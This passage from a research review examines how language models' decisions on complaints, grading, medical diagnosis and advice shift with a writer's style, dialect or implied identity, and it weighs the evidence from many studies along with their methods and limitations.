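Delivery explains four to seven times as much of each gap as content does, but less than half of the total, and structure explains almost as much as delivery. Priest nevertheless describes the gaps as mainly a matter of delivery. The distinction between delivery and structure matters for fairness because a bank has no good reason to pay more for polite or formal prose, while a complaint that puts events in order and supports its claims with reasons is easier to assess. Priest calls structure relevant only to procedure.

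The decomposition relies on associations, so it doesn't prove that delivery caused the gaps. An unmeasured feature that tends to accompany formal prose could be responsible. The attribute scores also come from only one model, Jev, and may be biased. If Jev rates any polished text as better argued, for example, some of the effect of delivery will be attributed to structure.

GPT-4o-mini's education gap was larger when the style was more obvious. The gap was 0.053 tiers where Jev could tell the intended education level with a probability of at least 60%, and 0.009 elsewhere, which is compatible with zero. GPT-4o-mini may be guessing the writer's education and favouring graduates, but the polish of the prose could also affect its decision directly, since obvious guises differ more in polish. GPT-4o-mini's own guesses don't support the first explanation, because it labelled nearly all the guises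 "college".

### Do the systems respond to facts?

As a positive control, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit the facts of 200 complaints. One edit strengthened the case by adding a specific, documented bank error that had cost the writer money. Another weakened it by making the problem the writer's own mistake or a result of terms the writer had agreed to.

| System | Stronger case, in tiers | Weaker case, in tiers | Distance between the two, as a multiple of the largest style gap |
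|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.17 | −0.41 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.89 | −0.39 | 387 |
| Jev | +0.76 | −0.30 | 75 |

All three systems clearly respond to facts. The multiples don't measure how much more facts matter than style in general, because they depend on how drastic the edits are, and a documented error by the bank practically decides the case. A third edit multiplied every sum in the complaint by ten. It raised the share of monetary awards by only 6 to 12 percentage points for the GPT models, though this is still many times the largest style gap.

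GPT-5-mini's multiple is high because its largest style gap was only about 0.003 tiers, roughly a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's. An auditor who looked only at gaps between groups would rank GPT-5-mini first because its gaps were the smallest, even though its decisions for individuals were the least stable. But the two GPT models judged different rewrites, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

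If a rewrite changes a fact, a different decision may be correct. Priest therefore had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare rewrites with their originals without seeing the decisions. They checked all 36 versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote of each of 40 complaints and flagged any change that might reasonably affect the remedy. Claude flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, after weighting to represent the full set of complaints. Most of the changes concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility or events. For example, a rewriter might turn "the bank made an error" into "I think the bank may have made an error".

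Both auditors caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits that strengthened or weakened a case, but they seldom agreed about the subtler changes in the style rewrites. Only 1.8% of the rewrites were flagged by both. Their agreement scored 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The true rate of fact drift could therefore be higher or lower than either auditor's figure.

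Fact drift doesn't seem to explain the main results. Priest removed every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or that had a changed dollar amount. GPT-4o-mini still made different monetary decisions in 4.7% of pairs of the remaining versions, compared with 5.0% before. Its class gap barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047 tiers. These figures come from only 40 complaints, and any changes that both auditors missed would still be in the data.

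### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If delivery causes the gaps, giving every complaint the same delivery should remove them. Priest tested this on all 36 guises of 500 complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version in plain, polite, neutral English with the events in order, and the systems then judged the rewritten versions.

| Gap, in tiers | As written | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
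| GPT-4o-mini, college minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high minus low class | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by an estimated 94% and its class gap by an estimated 87%, but both estimates have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the reduction in the class gap runs from 0.007 to 0.034 tiers, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The class gap in monetary awards only about halved, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. A repeat on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

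For Jev, the same treatment reversed two gaps, so younger and less educated styles did better. Priest doesn't establish why, though the standardiser left some of the original vocabulary in place, so the versions still differed somewhat by guise. A company that tested the method on GPT-4o-mini and then used it with Jev would have replaced one bias with another of nearly the same size.

Standardising did not make decisions for individuals detectably more stable. The average difference between two versions fell from 0.147 to 0.138 tiers for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and stayed the same for Jev. This makes sense if decisions are sensitive to wording in general, because a standardised complaint is one more wording. Priest also tried using three standard styles and taking a majority vote. The share of pairs with different monetary decisions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini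 and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost.

The systems remained as sensitive as before to the strengthened and weakened facts, but at least one auditor flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. Standardising also made complaints less emotional. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, so Priest recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for any human who reviews the case.

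Complainants can also polish their own writing with a language model, and Shin and colleagues suggest that this could make outcomes more equal. That would happen only if the people who write least formally use the models at least as much as everyone else. A company that standardises every complaint avoids the problem of unequal use, but the writers lose control over how it presents their case.

### From remedies to blame

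Priest's results are the best available evidence on age, education and class, but they come from a narrow setting. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small models, well behind the leading ones, and Jev is built for this kind of decision. All the complaints were in English and about American financial companies, and the styles are a language model's imitation of how each group writes. Priest did not test dialect, race, gender or English as a second language, so the small gaps are not evidence for or against the large differences in how models rate speakers of AAE.

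The task also differs from giving a moral verdict. The prompt defined each remedy, gave examples and stated how often banks use it. Questions about a quarrel seldom come with such criteria, so style may influence the answer more. The narrator of a complaint is also always the accuser. Polished writing may help by making an accusation more believable, but it might do nothing for a narrator who admits to scraping their brother's car. It could even count against them if it makes them sound like an adult and the model excuses teenagers more readily.

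### Scoring call-centre workers

Companies also use language models to judge how their employees speak to customers. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, researchers at the company Observe.AI had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real calls, such as whether the employee had resolved the customer's problem. They then changed the employee's name or way of speaking, or added background information, and counted how often the answer flipped. These are averages over the models:

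| Change | Flips |
|---|---|
| None (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Name typical of another ethnic group | 6.0% |
| More or less polite | 6.9% |
| More or less formal | 7.1% |
| More or less direct | 7.6% |
| More or less empathetic | 7.9% |
| Name and expressions typical of another ethnic group | 9.7% |
| Notes from the employee's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models are fairly robust to style, since changing it flipped about as many answers as changing a name. Their second test, with eight models and 1,200 artificial transcripts, suggests less robustness, because changing formality flipped 10.9% of answers, more than any other change except coaching notes. The artificial calls were about a quarter as long as the real ones, so the altered phrases may have made up more of the text. If that explains the difference, style could matter more in a short personal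 story than in a twenty-minute call, but the two sets of calls also differ in other ways.

Some flips are fair. Two-thirds of the questions were subjective, and several were about the employee's manner. One was whether the employee matched the customer's tone, and under its criteria, robotic or overly formal speech counts against the employee. A model that changes its answer to that question when the employee speaks more formally is following its instructions. In Priest's study, by contrast, none of the criteria for a remedy concerned how the customer wrote.

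Some of the edits for ethnicity also changed what the employee said. To make one employee sound white, the rewriting model had them tell a customer who had paid a scammer that such stories were "a dime a dozen". A supervisor might reasonably mark that down as dismissive regardless of the employee's ethnicity. An automatic check rejected up to a fifth of the edits that added ethnic or religious expressions because they altered the meaning, and human reviewers approved about 98% of the rest. This example suggests that the checks were lenient, so the rise from 6.0% to 9.7% when expressions accompany the name may overstate the effect of ethnicity.

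The flip rates also don't show whether formal or polite employees do better or worse, because the study counts changes in both directions together.

The researchers also tried telling eight of the models to ignore identity, background information and style. Flips fell for seven of them, including by 4.2 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and rose slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the same prompt, the researchers also told the models to quote evidence from the transcript and to answer "No" if they found none. Clearer criteria alone can make answers more consistent, so the instruction to ignore style may not account for the whole drop.

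## Tests in which the right answer is known

Maths problems and medical exam cases have correct answers, so researchers can count a model's errors in each writing style. They can then investigate whether the model misunderstood the text, or understood it but still judged it more harshly. When a model's verdict on a quarrel changes with the narrator's style, nobody can say for certain which verdict was wrong, because there is no answer key for whether someone behaved badly.

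The type of task helps to show whether a model is marking writers down for their style or having trouble understanding their text. Either could lower the mark a model gives a student's answer. But a model that has to solve a problem itself has no one's work to mark down, so a loss of accuracy suggests trouble understanding the text, although the model might also work through the problem less thoroughly for some writers.

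### Marking correct answers

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once in non-native phrasing. One informal maths answer starts "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides so 2x = 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version from 1 to 10. The table shows the average number of points a rewrite lost.

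| Subject and style | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essay, non-native | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essay, grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, informal | 0.35 | at most 0.20 |
| Programming, informal | at most 0.05 | at most 0.20 |

The upper limits are based on each model's average over all nine combinations of subject and style. Outside the essays, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points that Qwen took off maths answers written in a non-native style. Llama's 0.35-point difference in maths could be due to chance.

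Every prompt told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language, but the essays still lost marks. The researchers never ran the test without this instruction, so it may have reduced the penalty or had no effect.

Of the three subjects, marking essays is the most like giving a moral verdict, because the marker has to weigh an argument rather than check a result. The right mark is also least certain for essays, because the researchers made the rewrites and set the reference marks themselves, and rewriting a careful argument in slang can easily drop a qualification or a reason. Some of the 1.90 points may therefore be a fair response to a slightly worse essay.

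The even marks in mathematics are weak evidence that style does not affect the models' marking. Both models gave most maths answers nearly full marks, and their marks did not correlate with the reference marks, which ranged from 7 to 10 across the dataset. A marker who gave every answer a 10 would also show no style penalty. A better test would include wrong answers as a positive control.

For *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 correct and 20 incorrect answers to science and maths questions, each in mainstream English and in a version with features typical of second-language writers. Three small models judged the answers right or wrong, with an instruction to ignore grammar and dialect. Qwen2.5-7B rejected all the wrong answers, while Mistral-7B accepted about a quarter of them.

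Among the correct answers, the verdict changed in 2 of 120 comparisons. Both changes came from Qwen and went against the second-language version, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Qwen's confidence changed more than its verdicts. Its average probability of "correct" fell from 99.3% to 93.9%, and it was lower for the second-language version of 95% of the answers. A drop of that size might change the verdict on a borderline answer, even if it doesn't on a clearly correct one.

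### Patients in their own words

Medical exam cases usually describe the patient in a doctor's prose. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 of these cases in three voices. The clinical voice kept the medical wording. In the socioeconomic voice, patients described their illness in everyday terms and talked about money and work. In the cultural voice, they talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose from the exam's answer options.

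| Voice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clinical | 63.5% |
| Socioeconomic | 54.6% |
| Cultural | 53.1% |

All twelve models did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical voice. Together the models made 26% more errors, and the larger ones lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

One patient is a shopkeeper who has become rude and forgetful over eight months. In the clinical version he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia that changes behaviour. In the cultural version he says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom. But the metaphor can't be the only cause, because 8 of 11 also chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic version, where the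 man plainly says he "ain't seeing things" and the whole original exam text follows his account.

The voices differ in more than style. The patients' accounts are in the first person, are over twice as long as the clinical ones, and were generated at a higher temperature. Three doctors checked 300 retellings and found no fact missing or altered, but language models that looked for additions found at least one new medically relevant detail in 79% to 94% of the patients' accounts. Accuracy did not fall further as additions or length increased. Among the 106 questions with the fewest additions and an explicit age in every version, the accuracy gap was still 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 9.6 overall. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to these particular retellings and do not claim that register alone caused it.

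*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), a study with tighter control, reached the opposite result. It used 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six registers, including a very polite one and one that imitated patients with little education. The researchers rewrote only the complaint and the history of the current illness, typically about 120 Chinese characters in total, and left the past history and examination unchanged. The models could therefore still rely on findings in ordinary medical language, which may explain why the two studies differ. A narrator's account of a quarrel has no such neutral section.

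### Three remedies

Singh and colleagues also tested ways to close the gap. In one, they instructed the models to ignore how patients describe their symptoms. In others, the model first rewrote the account as a clinical case or extracted the facts into a fixed form, then answered without seeing the original. The figures are averages over the eleven models that could follow the rewriting instructions.

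| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step and ignore style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Telling the models to ignore style narrowed the accuracy gap by 14%, but only by making them less accurate on the clinical versions, with no improvement on the patients' versions. Extracting the facts into a form halved the gap, but it lowered accuracy on every version, most of all on the clinical ones. The form had no field for remedies or exposures, so one that included them might reduce accuracy less.

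Rewriting first also halved the gap and raised the accuracy of the answers to patients by 3.9 points. This resembles the standardisation that Priest tried on complaints, but here the decisions could be checked against an answer key, and they improved. Since the same model did the rewriting and the answering, it must have been able to get more from the patient's account than it used when answering directly. Difficulty reading the account explains this better than a penalty against the speaker does. The remaining gap supports the same explanation, because in a sample that the researchers audited, it disappeared once they accounted for how many of the patient's facts had survived the rewrite.

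Part of the benefit arose because the second step supplied the exam's original question, which many of the patients' accounts had reworded. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points when the accounts already contained the original wording and by 5.6 points when they did not.

The rewrites also contained invented details. Of the rewrites based on patients' accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and it was typically off by about eight years. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, included a measurement or dose that was not in the account. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. A rewritten account of a dispute could similarly contain an invented threat or promise.

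### Patients who have to be asked

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into consultations in which one language model played the patient and fifteen others took turns as the doctor, who had to ask for the facts. The patient's answers came from a fixed medical record, but the patient's education, fluency, occupation and mood varied.

Diagnostic accuracy was 7 to 8 percentage points higher for the most educated patient than for the least educated. It was also lower for patients who spoke broken English or had manual jobs, but mood made little difference. A gap of 7 or 8 points is large because the models diagnosed only 17% to 42% of cases correctly in conversation. GPT-4o scored 67% when it was given the full record and 32% when it had to gather the information by asking questions.

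The facts that the doctor models received varied from patient to patient. In one case of heart failure, a patient with little education talked about eating too much salt. The model asked general questions and missed the diagnosis. An educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model then asked about breathlessness when lying down and made the correct diagnosis. Mohamed and colleagues examined a sample of 943 wrong diagnoses and found that the model had failed to ask the decisive questions in 30% of them.

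Apart from misunderstanding and penalty, a speaker's background can affect the outcome through omission, because the speaker may not think to mention a fact the model needs. Experiments that rewrite a finished story can't detect this effect because they aim to keep the facts the same in every version. A language model also generated the uneducated patients' speech here, so the size of the effect among real patients is unknown.

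### Grammar that leads to wrong answers

In the medical studies, many features of the text change at once. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software that applies one grammatical rule at a time. They converted about 35,000 multiple-choice questions into six dialects of English and gave them to three small models. Three features of African American English (AAE) stood out. The examples are questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly only in the mainstream version.

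| Feature | Mainstream question | Changed question | Average loss where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid | is it a difference between … | 3.1 points |
| "Y'all" for "you" | can you drive with a beer in texas | can y'all drive … | 1.3 points |
| No "is" | Which fraction is greater than 2 over 5? | Which fraction greater than 2 over 5? | 1.0 point |

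Applying just one of these rules to questions that a model had answered correctly in mainstream English caused 64% to 85% of the accuracy loss caused by fully converting the questions into an American dialect.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, also covers only questions that the model first got right. This exaggerates the harm because it counts answers that become wrong and leaves out those that become right. On one benchmark, Gemma-2B had 34.1% accuracy in both mainstream and Singaporean English. On the questions it had answered correctly in mainstream English, its accuracy was 21.6 points lower in Singaporean English. Its answers were unstable, but the dialect did not make them less accurate on average. Over all the converted questions, AAE lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

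Some of the errors look like misreadings. For example, "Is it a difference" could confuse a reader who takes "it" to refer to something. But when a question began "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval", GPT-4o-mini gave the value for a 95% interval, which is far more common in textbooks. Misreading "y'all" would not explain that error. The unusual wording seems to have made the model more likely to get a clearly stated detail wrong.

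### Dialect written by its speakers

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Across thirteen models, average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the original problems to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. The researchers also generated AAE with grammatical rules, but even the heaviest use of the rules lowered accuracy less than the human rewrites did.

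The human writers changed phrasing as well as grammar. For example, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up". Rules that delete "is" or insert "finna" don't produce such phrases, so tests built on rules probably underestimate the loss of accuracy that speakers experience. But "wrap it up" is also less precise than "encode the answer", so part of the larger loss with human rewrites may come from missing detail. However, other people and a language model checked that the essential information was still there.

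Lin and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on AAE only because they failed to understand it. They added typing errors to the mainstream problems until these were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE text. The larger models still did worse on AAE, which the researchers take as evidence that poor comprehension is not the whole cause. Bui and colleagues similarly found that German dialect was easier for models to predict than randomly distorted text but attracted more bias.

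Predictability is a poor measure of understanding, though. Readers can usually correct a typing error, but they can misread a familiar-looking phrase without noticing anything odd. GPT-4o, for example, took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark and missed the instruction to use that name. The typing-error test doesn't rule out such misreadings.

On planning problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 78% in mainstream English to 31% in AAE when it answered directly, but only from 76% to 66% when it reasoned step by step. It must therefore have been able to understand many of the AAE problems it got wrong when answering directly. Asking models to rephrase a problem in mainstream English before solving it also helped, but AAE scores remained below the original scores for mainstream English.

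Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to translate exam questions into African American English (AAE) and tested seven models on them. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology, and 4 on logic puzzles. The exam questions came from a benchmark on which GPT-4o-mini had lost only 2.3 points when the AAE was generated by rules. The two tests used different models, but the method of translation probably affected the results too. When the researchers translated the questions back, 93.7% matched the original meaning, so changed meanings could account for some of the loss.

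Over ten runs per question, all seven models, including GPT-4, also gave less consistent answers to questions in AAE than to questions in mainstream English. The noise floor can therefore depend on the dialect.

Prompts helped more here than in the medical study. A combination of instructions, including one to recognise the dialect and one to answer as an expert teacher, reduced GPT-4's gap from 10.7 to 4.8 points, mostly by improving its AAE answers. Telling a model how to read a dialect may work better than telling it to ignore the dialect.

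Most of these models are old or small. The strongest that Lin and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1, lost only 2.6 points. But *The Dialect Tax* (2026) repeats their test on newer models and still finds a gap in every family and size. The researchers also made nine models read the text letter by letter instead of in the usual chunks, to check whether the gap arose because unusual spellings were breaking words up badly. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so the chunks are not the main cause.

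### From correct answers to fair verdicts

Misunderstanding carries over most directly to moral verdicts, because a model has to work out what happened before it can judge. Suppose the brother's car was already scratched, and the narrator writes "it was a scratch on the door before I took it". In AAE this can mean that there was already a scratch. A model that misses this meaning could blame the narrator for damage that someone else caused. The verdict on such a story has no known right answer, but a researcher can check whether the model understood this fact by asking it, in each guise, whether the door was already scratched. If it always answers correctly and the verdict still differs between guises, a misreading of that fact is not the reason.

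The size of an accuracy loss on these tests does not predict the size of a shift in moral verdicts, so a ten-point loss in diagnosis does not imply ten points more blame. A misreading that changes an exam answer usually makes it wrong, so these errors lower accuracy for the affected group. But a misread story can lead to either a harsher or a milder verdict, so the changes may largely cancel out in the average difference between groups.

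A penalty in essay marking is only indirect evidence about blame. A moral verdict concerns what the narrator did, whereas a mark rates the quality of the writing, so a model marking an essay may find it hard to separate the argument from the prose. The essay results make it plausible that style matters more when the judge has discretion, but they don't show whether casual prose would make a narrator seem more guilty or just younger.

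Rewriting the case was the most successful remedy in the medical tests, but it needs the most caution when applied to moral verdicts. Singh and colleagues told the models to leave out emotions, money worries and family pressure, which seldom decide a diagnosis. In a quarrel between brothers, however, fear or remorse can matter to the verdict, so removing them could change the case.

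## What models infer from real people's writing

In most experiments on style, researchers or language models write the texts, so the results may depend on how well the texts imitate a group's writing. People's own writing avoids that problem, but it varies in topic as well as style, and a model can react to either.

### Real conversations before factual questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before several hundred new questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. One question asked whether the user should see a doctor about a headache that had lasted two days. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered yes or no, or named a salary. The right answers did not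 depend on who was asking, and the wording was the same for everyone, so any difference in the answers between users had to come from the earlier conversation.

The study reports two scores for each group, compared with a reference group such as White users or people aged 18 to 24:

- The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which the model's answers to the two groups differ significantly, in either direction.
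- The bias score shows whether the answers lean the same way across all the questions in an area, for example towards seeing a doctor.

Suppose a model tells Black users to see a doctor 2 percentage points more often than White users on 30 of 100 questions, 2 points less often on 20, and equally often on the rest. If all 50 differences are statistically significant, the sensitivity is 50%, but the average difference is only 0.2 points. With thousands of conversations behind each question, even such small differences can be significant. Up to about 5% of questions would also count as sensitive by chance alone.

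Sensitivity was high. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on just under half of the medical questions, and for age, the models' answers differed on half or more of the questions in some areas. The bias scores show these directions:

| Area | Older users | Ethnicity, compared with White users |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Less often told to see a doctor | Most other groups more often told to seek care, users of mixed ethnicity less often |
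| Pay | Lower recommended salaries | Lower recommended salaries |
| Politics | More conservative answers | More liberal answers for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users |

The differences were small. The largest average pay gap was just over $400 a year. The other bias scores are in log odds. A score of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%, and the scores for ethnicity barely exceed 0.1.

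Kearney and colleagues conclude that the models inferred users' identity from their language and changed their answers accordingly. Their design can't establish this, because conversations about job hunting and religion differ in far more than style. They also acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. The ethnic comparison is weak evidence about African American English, because the vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa.

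The medical and legal results probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions. For each symptom, the researchers chose the duration and type of question that left the model most unsure, and they chose the location for each legal question in the same way. That helps reveal an effect, but most questions people ask are easier to answer. The bias scores may also be less certain than they look, because each conversation came before a hundred or more questions in every area and the statistical analysis has no term for the conversation. If one chat about luxury hotels raises all hundred salaries that follow it, the analysis treats the results as a hundred independent observations.

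### Topic and group

Both models are now dated, but later work found similar results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested three other models, including the newer Qwen3.6 27B, on the same conversations and another 26,521 from India and the United States. Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most distinct groups were $360 apart on average and $571 at most. The largest gap on yes-or-no questions was 4.9 percentage points. Individual conversations differed much more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

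The direction of a gap can also depend on the model. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users.

Conversation topics predicted the answers better than the users' characteristics did. Chats about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and chats about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Younger people talked more about job searches, which helps to explain their lower figures. The researchers also compared pairs of users directly. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users:

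| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discuss the same topic get recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A difference in topic adds about $180 to that gap, and a difference in group adds at most $14. The topics are only 22 broad categories, so the gap within a topic could come from finer details of content, the users' style, or the earlier chatbot's replies, which were also part of each conversation.

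Topic does not fully explain the small gaps between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues accounted for topic in their statistical analysis, the influence of users' characteristics typically fell by only about 14%. Style could explain some of the remaining influence, but nobody has measured its effect separately in these conversations.

### Guessing who wrote a text

To adjust its answers to a user's identity, a model would need some idea of what that identity was. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to guess the users' characteristics from 7,481 of the conversations. The table compares its percentage of correct guesses with that of a rule that always names the most common group.

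| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule only for English proficiency and gender. For education, it did no better than random guessing.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines one way such guesses go wrong. Three community college students had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness "has numerous interpretations" and that he was unsure if he was happy. The 28-year-old woman listed things she was grateful for, and the 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the three texts to the three writers and state their confidence. In a separate test, they estimated the ages without options to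 choose from. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Texts matched correctly | Average confidence | 17-year-old's text given to an adult | 17-year-old's age correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
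| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third of the texts right, so the last three models did no better than chance, despite their high confidence. They usually matched the boy's text to the 28-year-old woman. Gender may have influenced that choice, because every option combined an age with a gender.

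The models did much worse without options to choose from, but part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model that thinks a 17-year-old boy is 21 will correctly choose 17 when the other options are 28 and 45, but if it has to name an age, its answer of 21 counts as an error.

These figures are not general error rates for guessing age from writing, because the study used only three texts, all on one topic, and all three run against the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people. If older people do write more formally on average, a model that relies on formality will fail on these texts and still do better than chance on most others. Lee therefore presents the work as a case study. The study also did not compare the models with human readers, who might find the task just as hard.

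One of Lee's experiments suggests that models can take the situation into account. When Lee added to the prompt that writers may adapt to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. The three weakest models did not improve. But the added sentence nearly reveals why the boy wrote formally, and the same hint could mislead a model about a formal text by an adult.

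Such errors would matter most to someone describing a quarrel if the model were more lenient with teenagers, because a 16-year-old who writes carefully could then be judged as an adult. But Lee asked the models for an age, and a model may not guess one unprompted when it judges conduct. Style can also affect a decision even when a model's stated guesses about the writers barely differ, as Priest found with complaints.

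### Looking for a guess inside the model

Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a model adapts its answers to cues about users who never stated their identity. The cues can be opinions and interests as well as style. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, for example, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored four political opinions in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. In new conversations about other subjects, ChatGPT's answers followed the politics those opinions implied.

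Since a model may not report such a guess when asked, some researchers look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each stage, or layer, of processing a text. A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as the user's gender, from these numbers. The most common kind, a linear probe, gives each group a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples where the user's gender is known. It then predicts the group with the highest score. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the user's gender, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. A text's activations might also reveal how many commas it contains, even if the commas don't affect the model's answer.

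Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes on 14,000 artificial conversations with three small models. The simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some stereotypically linked to a group. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe labelled the user "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral interests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

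When users asked directly about their own identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Stereotypes sometimes appeared in answers to indirect questions. When a user asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned being Korean. Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama got it wrong in up to 38.6% of cases if they then mentioned interests stereotypically associated with another gender.

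There are reasons to be cautious about these readings. To get a reading, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" and examined the activations at that point. A model may form a guess only because the sentence prompts one. In neutral conversations, the age probe also drifted towards "child" for two of the models, which suggests that it was partly measuring something other than age. The cues were topics, such as miso soup or beer, while the user's grammar and formality stayed the same.

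Probes also did much worse on real conversations. In the later study of conversation topics, they usually beat simple guessing in some layers, but with low accuracy. They were best at detecting English proficiency, the characteristic in this set most directly related to writing.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see what happens. One method first estimates a direction, meaning the pattern by which activations differ when a cue is present. It then takes that pattern out while the model is producing its answer:

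new activations = h − α(v · h)v

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and v · h measures how strongly the pattern is present. Setting α to 1 removes the pattern, and a larger α reverses it. For example, if v · h was 2, it becomes −8 when α is 5.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether cues about a user's identity change film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that had the same structure and ended with the same request for five films. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, playground games or the slang phrase "no cap". Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White people did not significantly change those of any model.

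The more a cue changed the activations in the relevant layers, the more it tended to change which films the model recommended. The correlation was highest, at 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B, and weak where the recommendations did not shift.

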